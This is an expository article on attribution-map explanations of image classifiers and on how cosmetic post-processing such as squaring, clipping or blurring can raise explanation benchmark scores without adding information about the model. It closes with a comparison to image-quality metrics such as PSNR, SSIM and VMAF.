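# Cosmetic post-processing that raises explanation scores without raising insight

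## How explanations of neural networks are scored

A neural network that classifies images takes in a photograph's pixels and returns a number, the class score, for each category it has learned. It computes these scores with millions of learned weights, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly off the weights. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to supply that reason. Its most common product is the attribution map, which gives each input feature (a pixel, or a word in a text) a number for its importance to one output. For images, people usually view the map as a heatmap over the photograph.

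Many methods produce such maps, and the maps disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order of importance. Researchers therefore rank methods by numerical scores. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 publications on such measures and sorted them into 41 groups. Some of the scores go up when a researcher squares, blurs or rescales a finished map without running the network again, which is called cosmetic post-processing. How it works depends on how the maps are produced and which of their properties each score uses.

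### From the network to a map

Write $f(x)$ for the score of the class in question, $x_i$ for one input feature and $\phi_i$ for its attribution. The simplest method is the gradient,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the class score changes when the pixel changes very slightly. Its weakness is saturation. Sarpong and Commey give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the curve is almost flat by the time it reaches 1, and the gradient there is only 0.034. A feature that produced nearly the whole output looks irrelevant.

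Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by its gradient, $\phi_i = x_i\,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. In a linear model with weights $w_i$ this equals $w_i x_i$, exactly what the feature adds to the total. It does not fix saturation (the example still gives 0.034). *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) also points out that an image pixel with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If black is 0, a black ball on a white background gets no attribution, however much the network depends on it.

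Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a path. The user picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of the features, often a black image, and computes

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, and in the saturated example the method returns the full 0.993.

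Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient computation itself. Most image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive signal and turn a negative one into zero. The ordinary gradient computation runs backwards through the layers and lets the gradient through a ReLU only where the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation also discards negative gradients at that point:

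$$g^{(l)} = \mathbf{1}[z^{(l)} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[g^{(l+1)} > 0]\;g^{(l+1)},$$

where $z^{(l)}$ is the input to the unit and $g^{(l+1)}$ the gradient arriving from the layer above. Smilkov and colleagues found these the sharpest maps in their comparison, though prone to failure on images with a uniform background.

Grad-CAM works at a late layer of the network, where the image has become a stack of small grids $A^k$, the feature maps. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

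$$\phi_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid, typically 7 × 7 cells, so in an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The smooth blobs in published Grad-CAM pictures come from enlarging this grid.

SmoothGrad started from an observation about noise. Smilkov and colleagues saw the gradient at a single pixel swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so they averaged the gradients of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

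$$\phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

They got good pictures with noise at 10 to 20% of the image's value range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Each copy requires computing another gradient, whereas blurring a finished map requires none. The formula also varies. Sarpong and Commey write it with absolute values inside the average, and note that this version, unlike the signed one, is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

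### From a map to a picture

The raw gradient for a 224 × 224 colour photograph is a list of 150,528 positive and negative numbers, three for each pixel. Turning them into an image requires several decisions.

Each pixel's red, green and blue attribution values must first be merged into one. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) uses their mean. If the three values are +3, −3 and 0, the mean is 0 and the pixel doesn't show up in the heatmap. Using the largest absolute value instead gives the same pixel a 3, which may make it one of the brightest in the heatmap.

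Papers also differ in how they treat the sign of the values. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggested that the sign may reflect the lighting more than the object, since a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background produces positive ones. On handwritten digits, which are always white, a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class. *LibraGrad* (2024) sets every negative value to zero in its pictures.

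A few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest, and without a cap the figure can come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) clips values above the 99th percentile and below the 80th. The lower clip turns four fifths of the map into an even background and hides any faint attributions there.

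Blurring may come next, either on purpose or as a by-product of enlarging a coarse map. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, compared methods on about 45,000 brain scans and smoothed the maps with a Gaussian filter 4 mm wide at half its height. They said they did this for the sake of the score, to "reduce the penalty for activations just outside the ground truth mask". The mask marks the brain region that the map should highlight.

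Rescaling fits the numbers to a fixed range for display. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* shows one explanation under four normalizations, which divide by either the maximum or the 99th percentile of either a single map or a whole set of maps. Dividing each map by its own maximum makes a map of tiny attributions look as intense as a map of large ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scaled maps to the range from −1 to 1 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and acknowledged that this can hide properties such as the completeness of Integrated Gradients. Smilkov and colleagues found that the colour scale could also strongly affect the impression a map makes.

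Post-processing a map affects its score only if it happens before scoring, as it does in two recent benchmarks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) takes absolute values and rescales every map to the range from 0 to 1 before computing any metric. This is sensible, since its 13 methods produce numbers on very different scales and only some of them give signs. Siegel and colleagues take absolute values and blur, scale and cap the maps before scoring them. Applying the same processing to every method still affects the scores, and it may affect some methods' scores more than others. For example, blurring may change a Grad-CAM map less because the map is already smooth.

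### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people or matches what they have marked as relevant. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier answers "car" largely because of the road, a faithful saliency map highlights the road and scores badly against the box that a human annotator drew around the car. A map that highlights the car scores well, even though it misrepresents what the classifier relied on.

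Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person cannot tell by inspecting a strange heatmap whether the explanation method failed or the model really uses the wrong evidence. A sensible-looking heatmap is ambiguous too, because a faulty method can produce one even when the model uses the wrong evidence.

### The standard scores

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that left human annotation out, and proposed deletion and insertion. Deletion sorts the pixels by attribution and removes them in that order, the most important first, while recording the probability of the predicted class. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after the removal of the top $k$ of $d$ pixels, and $f$ is now the class probability, the score is the area under the curve, roughly

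$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

A low value is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on. Insertion instead adds pixels to an empty canvas in the same order, and a high value is good. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant grey and began insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to this choice of filler.

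Both scores need the map, the image, the model and a filler, but they use only the order of the pixels from the map. Multiplying all attributions by ten therefore leaves the scores unchanged, as does squaring a map that has no negative values. Taking absolute values does change the order, because a strongly negative pixel moves from the bottom to near the top. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) cites this dependence on rank alone to explain why its fidelity scores, including deletion, overlap heavily between methods whose maps differ markedly in magnitude and noise. The two scores remain in regular use. For example, *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports both, and the difference between them, as evidence for its new attribution method.

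For text, the usual pair is comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which go back to *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer. Let $r$ be the top-ranked words of an input $x$, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. Without the word "superb" the probability falls to 0.40, and with "superb" alone it is 0.90. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 (higher is better) and sufficiency is 0.05 (lower is better). Both scores are computed from the text, the model and the attributions, and again the attributions matter only through which words rank high enough to be selected. The overlap between the top-ranked words and the annotators' passages measures plausibility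 instead.

Infidelity uses much more of the map. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the attributions as a forecast of how the output will change when the input changes by a random amount $I$, and average the squared error of that forecast:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Infidelity depends on both the signs and the magnitudes in the map. For the linear model $f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2$, the gradient map $(2, -3)$ predicts the effect of every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. If the second feature increases by 1, the absolute-value map $(2, 3)$ predicts a difference of +3 where the true difference is −3, a squared error of 36. The doubled map $(4, -6)$ has the right signs and ranking, but its squared error is still 9. A benchmark that takes absolute values and rescales before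 computing infidelity therefore scores a different prediction from the one the method made. Yeh and colleagues also showed that averaging explanations over nearby inputs can lower infidelity, though this smoothing requires running the model again.

The same paper defines max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the input changes slightly. Lower scores are better, and Yeh and colleagues note that a constant map gets the best possible score even though it contains no information.

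Localization scores compare the map with a region that somebody has marked, and need no access to the model once the map exists. The pointing game counts a hit if the single highest pixel falls inside a box around the object, ignoring everything else in the map. A finer version, which Nishankar and colleagues call the energy-based pointing game and Siegel and colleagues call relevance mass accuracy, is the share of total attribution inside the marked region $M$:

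$$\text{Share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

This version uses magnitudes and ignores signs. The two versions can give very different impressions of the same maps. Nishankar and colleagues report that Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game on three of their eight networks. With the exact outline of the object as the region, the shares for those three were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. The boxes used in the pointing game are large and central, covering 59% of the average image, so even a randomly placed peak scores about 0.6.

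Localization by itself measures plausibility, as the example of the car on the road shows. It becomes evidence about faithfulness when researchers know which region the network depends on. To create such a case, Siegel and colleagues trained networks to predict measurements of a single brain region, corrected for overall properties of the brain. For the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, a network trained on whole scans explained 74% of the variance, and one trained on scans with the region blanked out explained none. If an explanation method attributes the prediction to other regions, that is evidence against the method, although Siegel and colleagues concede that a network may use other regions to undo the correction.

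Another test, ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new model on images without the top-ranked pixels. Randomization tests check that the map changes when the network's weights or the training labels are randomized.

A toy map shows how much the choices on the way to the picture can matter. Five pixels, A to E, have the attributions 8, 3, −4, 1 and −2, and the object covers A and B. The share inside the object and the order of deletion depend on what happens to the numbers first:

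| Treatment | Values for A to E | Share on the object | Order of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 8, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.61 | A, C, B, E, D |
| Absolute values, capped at 4 | 4, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.50 | A and C tied, then B, E, D |
| Absolute values, rescaled to 0–1 | 1.00, 0.29, 0.43, 0, 0.14 | 0.69 | A, C, B, E, D |
| Negative values set to zero | 8, 3, 0, 1, 0 | 0.92 | A, B, D, then C and E tied |

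Even rescaling changes the share, because it subtracts the smallest value before dividing, which removes proportionally more from the weak pixels. Setting the negatives to zero instead of flipping their sign raises the share from 0.61 to 0.92. The network is the same in every row and nobody has rerun it, so the higher scores add no insight into it.

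## When a change to an explanation is only cosmetic

Setting the negative values of the five-pixel map to zero is an example of a cosmetic transformation. To define the term exactly, write $M$ for the model, $X$ for the input and $E$ for the finished explanation that some method computed from the two. An operation $T$ is a cosmetic transformation if it produces its result $Z$ as

$$Z = T(E, X, R),$$

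where $R$ is random noise that does not depend on the model. $T$ may use the map, the photograph and a random number generator. It may not run the model, read its weights or compute another gradient.

The definition applies to individual steps, so a method can have both cosmetic and non-cosmetic steps. Grad-CAM needs the network for its feature maps and their weights. Its last two steps set the negative cells of the summed grid to zero and enlarge the grid. These steps are cosmetic because they use only the grid. Guided Backpropagation also discards negative numbers, but between layers, which changes what the earlier layers receive. That step is not cosmetic, because editing a finished gradient could not produce the same map.

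### Why processing cannot add information

Suppose a reader has the input and wants to find out about the model, for example which of several candidate networks produced a map. The mutual information $I(M;E\mid X)$ measures how much the map reduces this reader's uncertainty on average. If two candidates are equally likely and the map settles which one it was, the map provides one bit. If the map would look the same either way, it provides none. For every cosmetic transformation,

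$$I\big(M;\,T(E,X)\mid X\big)\;\le\;I(M;\,E\mid X).$$

This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, and it still holds when $T$ also uses random noise. The proof is short. The information in the pair $(E, Z)$ splits up in two ways:

$$I(M;E,Z\mid X)=I(M;E\mid X)+I(M;Z\mid E,X)=I(M;Z\mid X)+I(M;E\mid Z,X).$$

$Z$ depends only on $E$, $X$ and noise, so someone who already has $E$ and $X$ learns nothing more about the model from $Z$, and $I(M;Z\mid E,X)=0$. The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it gives the inequality. That term is the exact loss, which is the information about the model that the original map would still give to someone who had only the processed one.

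The inequality takes the input as given because $T$ may copy information from the input into the map. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that multiplying a map by the image could produce an edge where the photograph had a black-and-white edge, even if the map had none there. The new edge is information about the photograph, which the reader already has.

Squaring an explanation map can lose information, as an example with two linear models of four features shows. The first model has weights (3, −2, 1, 0), the second has weights (3, 2, 1, 0), and every input feature is 1, so gradient times input gives each model's weights as its map. The maps show that the second feature lowers the first model's output by 2 and raises the second model's output by 2. A reader who considers the two models equally likely gets one bit of information from the map about which model produced it. Squaring turns both maps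 into (9, 4, 1, 0), which leaves the reader with zero bits. No later step can recover the difference, because it would start from the same four numbers in both cases.

A localization score can still go up. If the marked region contains the first two features, the share of absolute attribution inside it is 5/6, or 0.83, for either of the original maps. Squaring the attributions raises it to 13/14, or 0.93.

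### Hard cases for the definition

SmoothGrad is not cosmetic, because it computes new gradients. In a toy example from Yeh and colleagues, the gradient of a function of two features, $a$ and $b$, flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) from one narrow band of inputs to the next. At the point (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), as if $b$ had no influence, yet raising $b$ to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18. SmoothGrad with very widely spread noise gives about (0.5, 0.5), which credits both features.

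Averaging the two entries of the finished map (1, 0) also gives (0.5, 0.5). A second model, $f = a$, ignores $b$. Its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns (1, 0), but averaging the finished map still gives (0.5, 0.5). That result is wrong for the second model, so the averaged map was right about the first only by luck.

It is harder to say whether a blur is cosmetic when its width comes from the network's architecture. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, smoothed finished maps and explained why the best width might depend on the network. Each late unit of an image network responds to a limited patch of the image, its receptive field. In a ReLU network, the gradient-times-input values over that patch add up to the unit's output, apart from constant terms. If the patch is small, a blur of about the same width could therefore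 summarize the model well.

Setting the blur width this way uses a fact about the model, so whether the blur is cosmetic depends on what the reader already knows. If all the candidate models share one architecture and differ only in their trained weights, the width is the same for all of them and doesn't help the reader tell them apart. The inequality then holds conditional on the architecture. A reader who doesn't know the architecture could learn a little about it from the width.

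Tuning on the benchmark is a more serious case. Suppose a researcher tries 20 blur widths and keeps the one with the best deletion score. Each blur is cosmetic on its own, but choosing the best one is not, because the score depends on the model's outputs. The processed map can therefore contain more information about the model than $E$ did, but only by at most $\log_2 m$ bits for a choice among $m$ settings, or about 4.3 bits for 20 widths.

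The larger problem is that picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the score. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied an analyst who looks at several results and then decides which one to report. They proved that the reported result exceeds its true value, on average, by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2I},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each result and $I$ is the mutual information between the choice and the results. Picking the highest of $m$ independent and equally good results gives $I = \ln m$. If the average score for each blur width has a standard error of 0.01, picking the best of 20 can add up to about 0.024 even when all the widths are equally good. Scores computed on the same images tend to rise and fall together, so the real excess is usually smaller. Fixing the width in advance removes this bias, and so does choosing it on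 one set of images and reporting the score on another.

A setting can suit the score even if nobody tuned it. Siegel and colleagues smoothed their brain maps to allow for near misses, and they also widened the target regions by 2 mm, which changes the score but not the map. The smoothing is cosmetic, however well it fits the benchmark, as long as nobody adjusted it after seeing results from the networks.

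A reversible contrast stretch is also cosmetic, although it loses no information. One example is taking the square root of a map whose values lie between 0 and 1. Squaring the result recovers the original map, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The picture can still change a great deal. On a screen with 256 grey levels, attributions between 0 and 0.01 occupy the four darkest levels before the square root and about 26 levels after it.

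Whether a step is reversible depends on the map as well as the step. Squaring is reversible if the map has no negative values. Rescaling each map to the range from 0 to 1 loses the original minimum and maximum unless someone records them, so (3, −2, 1, 0) and (30, −20, 10, 0) become the same map.

### The argument from information to insight

The inequality suggests a general argument against cosmetic improvements:

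1. A cosmetic transformation has access to the model only through the finished explanation.
2. Its output therefore contains no more information about the model than the explanation did.
3. More insight into a model requires more information about it.
4. So a cosmetic transformation cannot increase insight, and if a score rises after one, the score is flawed.

Step 1 restates the definition and step 2 is the theorem. Step 3 assumes that more insight requires more information. If that were true, nobody who had a network's weights could gain anything from an attribution map. The weights contain everything there is to know about the network, and every map is computed from the weights and the input, so no map can contain more information about the network than the weights do. People who have the weights still compute maps because they cannot read the weights.

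Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) proved a version of this for decisions in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. One of their examples is a physician who has a chest X-ray and a model's risk score and must decide whether to order a biopsy. An explanation that is a function of the input and the prediction cannot improve the expected outcome for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Anyone who offers explanations to people therefore assumes that people fall short of this ideal. The assumption is easy to accept, but it removes the support for step 3. That step faces two separate objections, one about the accuracy of the map and one about the person reading it.

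### A closer estimate with less information

An attribution map often estimates a quantity, such as the effect of removing each feature. Suppose the true effects are (5, 0, 0, −3, 0, 0) and a noisy method returns (5.4, 0.6, −0.5, −2.7, 0.3, −0.4). The squared errors add up to 1.11. Setting every value with magnitude below 1 to zero gives (5.4, 0, 0, −2.7, 0, 0), and the sum falls to 0.25. This step is cosmetic and irreversible, but it brings the map closer to the truth. The data processing inequality allows this because it limits only what an ideal reader could work out from the numbers, not how close they are to the true effects.

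The improvement depended on assuming that true effects are few and large, and that assumption came from neither the model nor the map. If the second feature's true effect was 0.6, the cutoff deleted a correct value.

For photographs, researchers can learn such assumptions from examples. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, added artificial noise to CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, and trained a standard network to classify them. In one arm of the experiment, they first cleaned the images with a denoiser that had learned what clean images look like from 15,000 other noise-free images. Denoising can't add information about the labels, but it lowered the error rate, with the largest relative gains at intermediate sizes of the training set.

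A denoiser for real networks' attribution maps has no clean copies to learn from, and it is often unclear whether the maps contain any noise to remove. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that the speckle in a gradient map might accurately reflect how the network decides, with pixels scattered across the image being central to its decision. An exactly computed gradient is noisy only as an estimate of something else, such as the effect of a larger change to the image. Anyone who claims to have denoised it, by blurring for instance, therefore has to say what it is meant to estimate.

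This objection therefore succeeds in principle, but it requires whoever processes the map to specify a target and give some evidence that the processed map is closer to it. A higher benchmark score is evidence of that only if the score measures distance from the same target.

### A clearer map for a limited reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of encryption. An encrypted message contains the same information as its plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. But the encrypted message is close to useless to any real reader until it is decrypted.

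To measure this, they replace the ideal reader with one who can use only a fixed set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules. Let $Y$ be the answer to some question about the model. The reader's remaining uncertainty after seeing $E$ is the average surprise under the best rule in the set, and usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without the map:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid E)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[E](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(E\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid E).$$

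If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information and processing cannot increase it. With a smaller set, processing can.

Suppose a feature's attribution is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability. The reader wants to know whether the feature matters strongly (a value of 3 or −3) but can only check whether a number is above a cutoff. For the signed values, the best cutoff is 2 or, equally, −2. With a cutoff of 2, every value above it is strong, but so are a third of the values below it, so the reader gets only 0.31 bits. If the reader takes absolute values first, a cutoff of 2 always gives the right answer, which provides one full bit, even though the total information in the number has fallen from two bits to one.

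The result reverses if the question is whether the feature raises or lowers the output. A cutoff at 0 on the signed values answers that perfectly, and the absolute values are useless for it. Usable information depends on the reader and the question. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the measure as relative to an observer. A claim that some processing makes maps more readable is therefore incomplete without a specified reader and question.

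None of this contradicts the theorem. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies usable information to testing datasets, explains that a transformation creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

Turgeman and Tirer calculated the size of the effect for a reader trained on limited data. Their reader is a classifier that assigns each point to the nearer of two class averages, which it estimates from $N$ examples per class. Before training, they project the data onto fewer dimensions while keeping the direction that separates the classes. With 2,000 dimensions, 100 examples per class, and class averages three standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of about 26%. Reducing the data to 1,000 dimensions lowers it to about 20%. A classifier using the true averages would have an error rate of 6.7% in both cases.

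When the two classes have equally many examples, the benefit holds for any finite number of them but shrinks to zero as the number grows. By analogy, a cosmetic step should help a beginner who looks at a few heatmaps more than it helps an expert or a program with plenty of practice. Experiments with the intended readers are therefore the way to assess readability.

### Three reasons a score can rise

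A cosmetic step may raise a score because it makes the map a better estimate of its target, because it helps the intended reader get more out of the map, or because the score is flawed. Max-sensitivity has an extreme flaw: a constant map gets the best possible score, and a cosmetic step can make any map constant.

An explanation can also become more accurate without becoming easier to read. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of birds and frogs with captions, so that one network relied on the image and the other on the caption. They then asked 16 people to work out from the explanations which half of the input each network used. SmoothGrad made the gradient maps substantially more accurate, lowering their infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. The proportion of networks that people judged correctly went from 0.47 to 0.50, which is what guessing would achieve. Each person judged two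 networks, so the difference is one more correct answer out of 32. People reached 0.88 with an explanation that the researchers had built to minimize infidelity on this task, so they could do the task when the explanation was good enough.

Each reason calls for a different check. To test for a better estimate, researchers can use a model whose true attributions they know, such as the linear models above, and measure the error before and after the step. To test readability, they can ask people questions about the model and count correct answers. A flaw in the score is the easiest to look for. It takes a control in which the same $T$ acts on a map $E_0$ that contains nothing about the model, for instance random numbers. By the data processing inequality, $T(E_0, X)$ contains nothing about the model either. Write $S$ for the score, with higher values better, and compare the two gains:

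$$\Delta = S\big(T(E,X)\big)-S(E),\qquad \Delta_0 = S\big(T(E_0,X)\big)-S(E_0).$$

If $\Delta_0$ is as large as $\Delta$, the step produces the same gain without any information from the model, so the gain is not evidence of insight.

A good control map shares the real map's general tendencies, such as a bright centre. Suppose an object covers the middle three pixels in a row of five, and a map is always (1, 2, 4, 2, 1), whatever the model. Its share on the object is 0.80. Squaring gives (1, 4, 16, 4, 1) and a share of 0.92. The gain of 0.12 comes entirely from photographers' tendency to put objects in the middle. Uniform random noise would not show this gain, because it puts about 60% of its attribution on the object both before and after squaring. Shuffling the real map's pixels does not quite give a blank control, because the values may still reveal something about the model even without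 their positions.

In a well-known 2009 check of brain-imaging methods, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Standard analyses at the time did not correct for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need similar checks, including formal tests against networks known to lack the mechanism the explanation claims to find.

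Studies with human readers can also use a blank control. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting the words with the largest weights in the model raised people's accuracy by 0.10 over having no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13). Highlighting random words raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). Without the random condition, the whole 0.10 would have looked like a benefit of knowing which words the model relied on, rather than only 0.03. Even that 0.03 is in some doubt because the intervals overlap.

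## How image quality scores were raised without better images

Video engineers have had the same problem with scores, but it is easier to diagnose in video. When a streaming service compresses a film, some detail is lost, and its engineers compute a score to estimate how much the picture suffered. Simple filters can raise that score too, but researchers can check whether the picture really improved, because the original film still exists and they can show both versions to viewers.

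### Comparing a picture with its original

A full-reference metric scores an image by comparing it with an original that counts as perfect. The simplest one is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same number in decibels, with higher values better. For an original $x$ and an altered copy $y$ with $N$ pixels and brightness values from 0 to 255,

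$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}} .$$

Neither MSE nor PSNR depends on the kind of error in an image. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of about 210, or a PSNR of about 25 dB. The copy with a uniform change in brightness still looked good, while the blurred and heavily compressed copies had permanently lost detail.

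Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two images and averages the results. Each patch gets a product of three terms:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\underbrace{\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}}_{\text{luminance}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}}_{\text{contrast}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_2/2}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2/2}}_{\text{structure}} .$$

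Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean brightness, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two patches. The luminance term equals 1 if the means are equal, and the contrast term equals 1 if the standard deviations are equal. The structure term is close to the correlation coefficient, so it equals 1 if light and dark fall in the same places. The small constants (usually 6.5 and 58.5 for this brightness range) keep the fractions stable in patches that are nearly black or nearly uniform.

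For a patch with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the two metrics give different orders:

| Change to the patch | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 14.5 brighter | 210 | 0.99 |
| Contrast raised by half | 100 | 0.93 |
| Contrast halved | 100 | 0.82 |

On the boat image, SSIM was 0.99 after the brightness change, 0.92 after the contrast stretch and 0.71 after the blur. Wang and colleagues designed SSIM so that only an identical image reaches the maximum of 1. Any filter applied to a perfect original therefore lowers its SSIM, whether or not people like the result.

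### Why a blurred picture can win on squared error

Programs that remove noise or enlarge small photographs have to guess the missing detail. Suppose a white dot was equally likely to have been in the left pixel of a neighbouring pair, (1, 0), or the right, (0, 1). A program that picks one of these is right half the time and otherwise has a total squared error of 2, so its average error is 1. A program that produces a grey smear, (0.5, 0.5), always has an error of 0.5, so it scores better even though its output looks like neither possible original.

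Blau and Michaeli (2017) explain in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that the best guess under squared error is the average of the possible originals, weighted by their probability. An average of sharp images is usually blurry, which they demonstrated with noisy pictures of handwritten digits. Choosing the single most probable image avoided the blur, but their collection included some blank pictures, and as the noise increased, the most probable image was more and more often blank.

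They then separated two meanings of quality. Distortion is the average difference $\Delta$ between the restored image $\hat X$ and the original $X$. Perceptual quality is how hard it is to tell restored images from real ones, whatever their originals were. Even an ideal judge who sees one image at a time can tell them apart only with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 d_{TV}$, where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far the distribution of restored images lies from that of real ones. With $d$ for this or a similar distance, the best perceptual quality available at distortion $D$ is

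$$P(D)=\min\; d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D .$$

Blau and Michaeli proved that this function never rises as $D$ grows. A program on the curve can reduce its distortion further only by producing less natural images. The result holds for every full-reference metric, including SSIM, so a better distortion formula can't remove the conflict. For most common distances, the curve is also convex, so the last small reduction in distortion causes the largest loss of naturalness.

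For squared error, there is a limit to the price. A program that picks at random among the possible originals, according to their probability, produces perfectly natural images at twice the minimum error, a loss of about 3 dB. The white dot is an instance, with errors of 1 and 0.5. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) uses a formula from 2021 for the whole curve,

$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2,$$

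where $D^*$ is the minimum error, $P$ measures how far the restored images as a group are from real ones (the Wasserstein-2 distance), and $P^*$ is that distance for the blurry best guess. A program can move along the curve by mixing a sharp guess with the blurry one. Guessing (0.75, 0.25) or (0.25, 0.75) for the dot halves the distance, and the average error rises only from 0.5 to 0.625.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, using six distortion metrics. On all six, no program combined the lowest distortion with the most natural images, and among the programs that came closest, those with lower distortion produced less natural images. They recommended reporting a score for each. A blur that raises PSNR may really improve accuracy, like setting small attributions to zero in the earlier example, while making the image look worse.

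### How contrast raised VMAF

Netflix built VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion) to predict viewers' ratings. The program compares each frame with the original on several simpler measures, then combines the results using a regression trained on people's ratings of sample videos. Scores normally run from 0 to 100. In a Netflix memo, *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, Li (2020) found that VMAF's response to contrast comes from two of the simpler measures.

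One of them, visual information fidelity (VIF), models a patch of the altered frame as the original multiplied by a gain $g$, plus some noise from the damage. The viewer's eye then adds noise of its own. VIF is the information that reaches the viewer from the altered patch, divided by the information that reaches the viewer from the original. For one patch,

$$\text{VIF}=\frac{\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{g^2\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_N^2}\right)}{\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_N^2}\right)},$$

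where $\sigma_C^2$ is the variance of the original patch, $\sigma_V^2$ that of the damage and $\sigma_N^2$ that of the noise in the eye. Compression softens a picture, so $g$ is normally below 1 and VIF is too. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 makes $g$ 1.5 without adding any noise. For the patch in the table above, with a variance of 400 and an eye noise of 2, VIF rises to 1.15. SSIM for the same change falls to 0.93.

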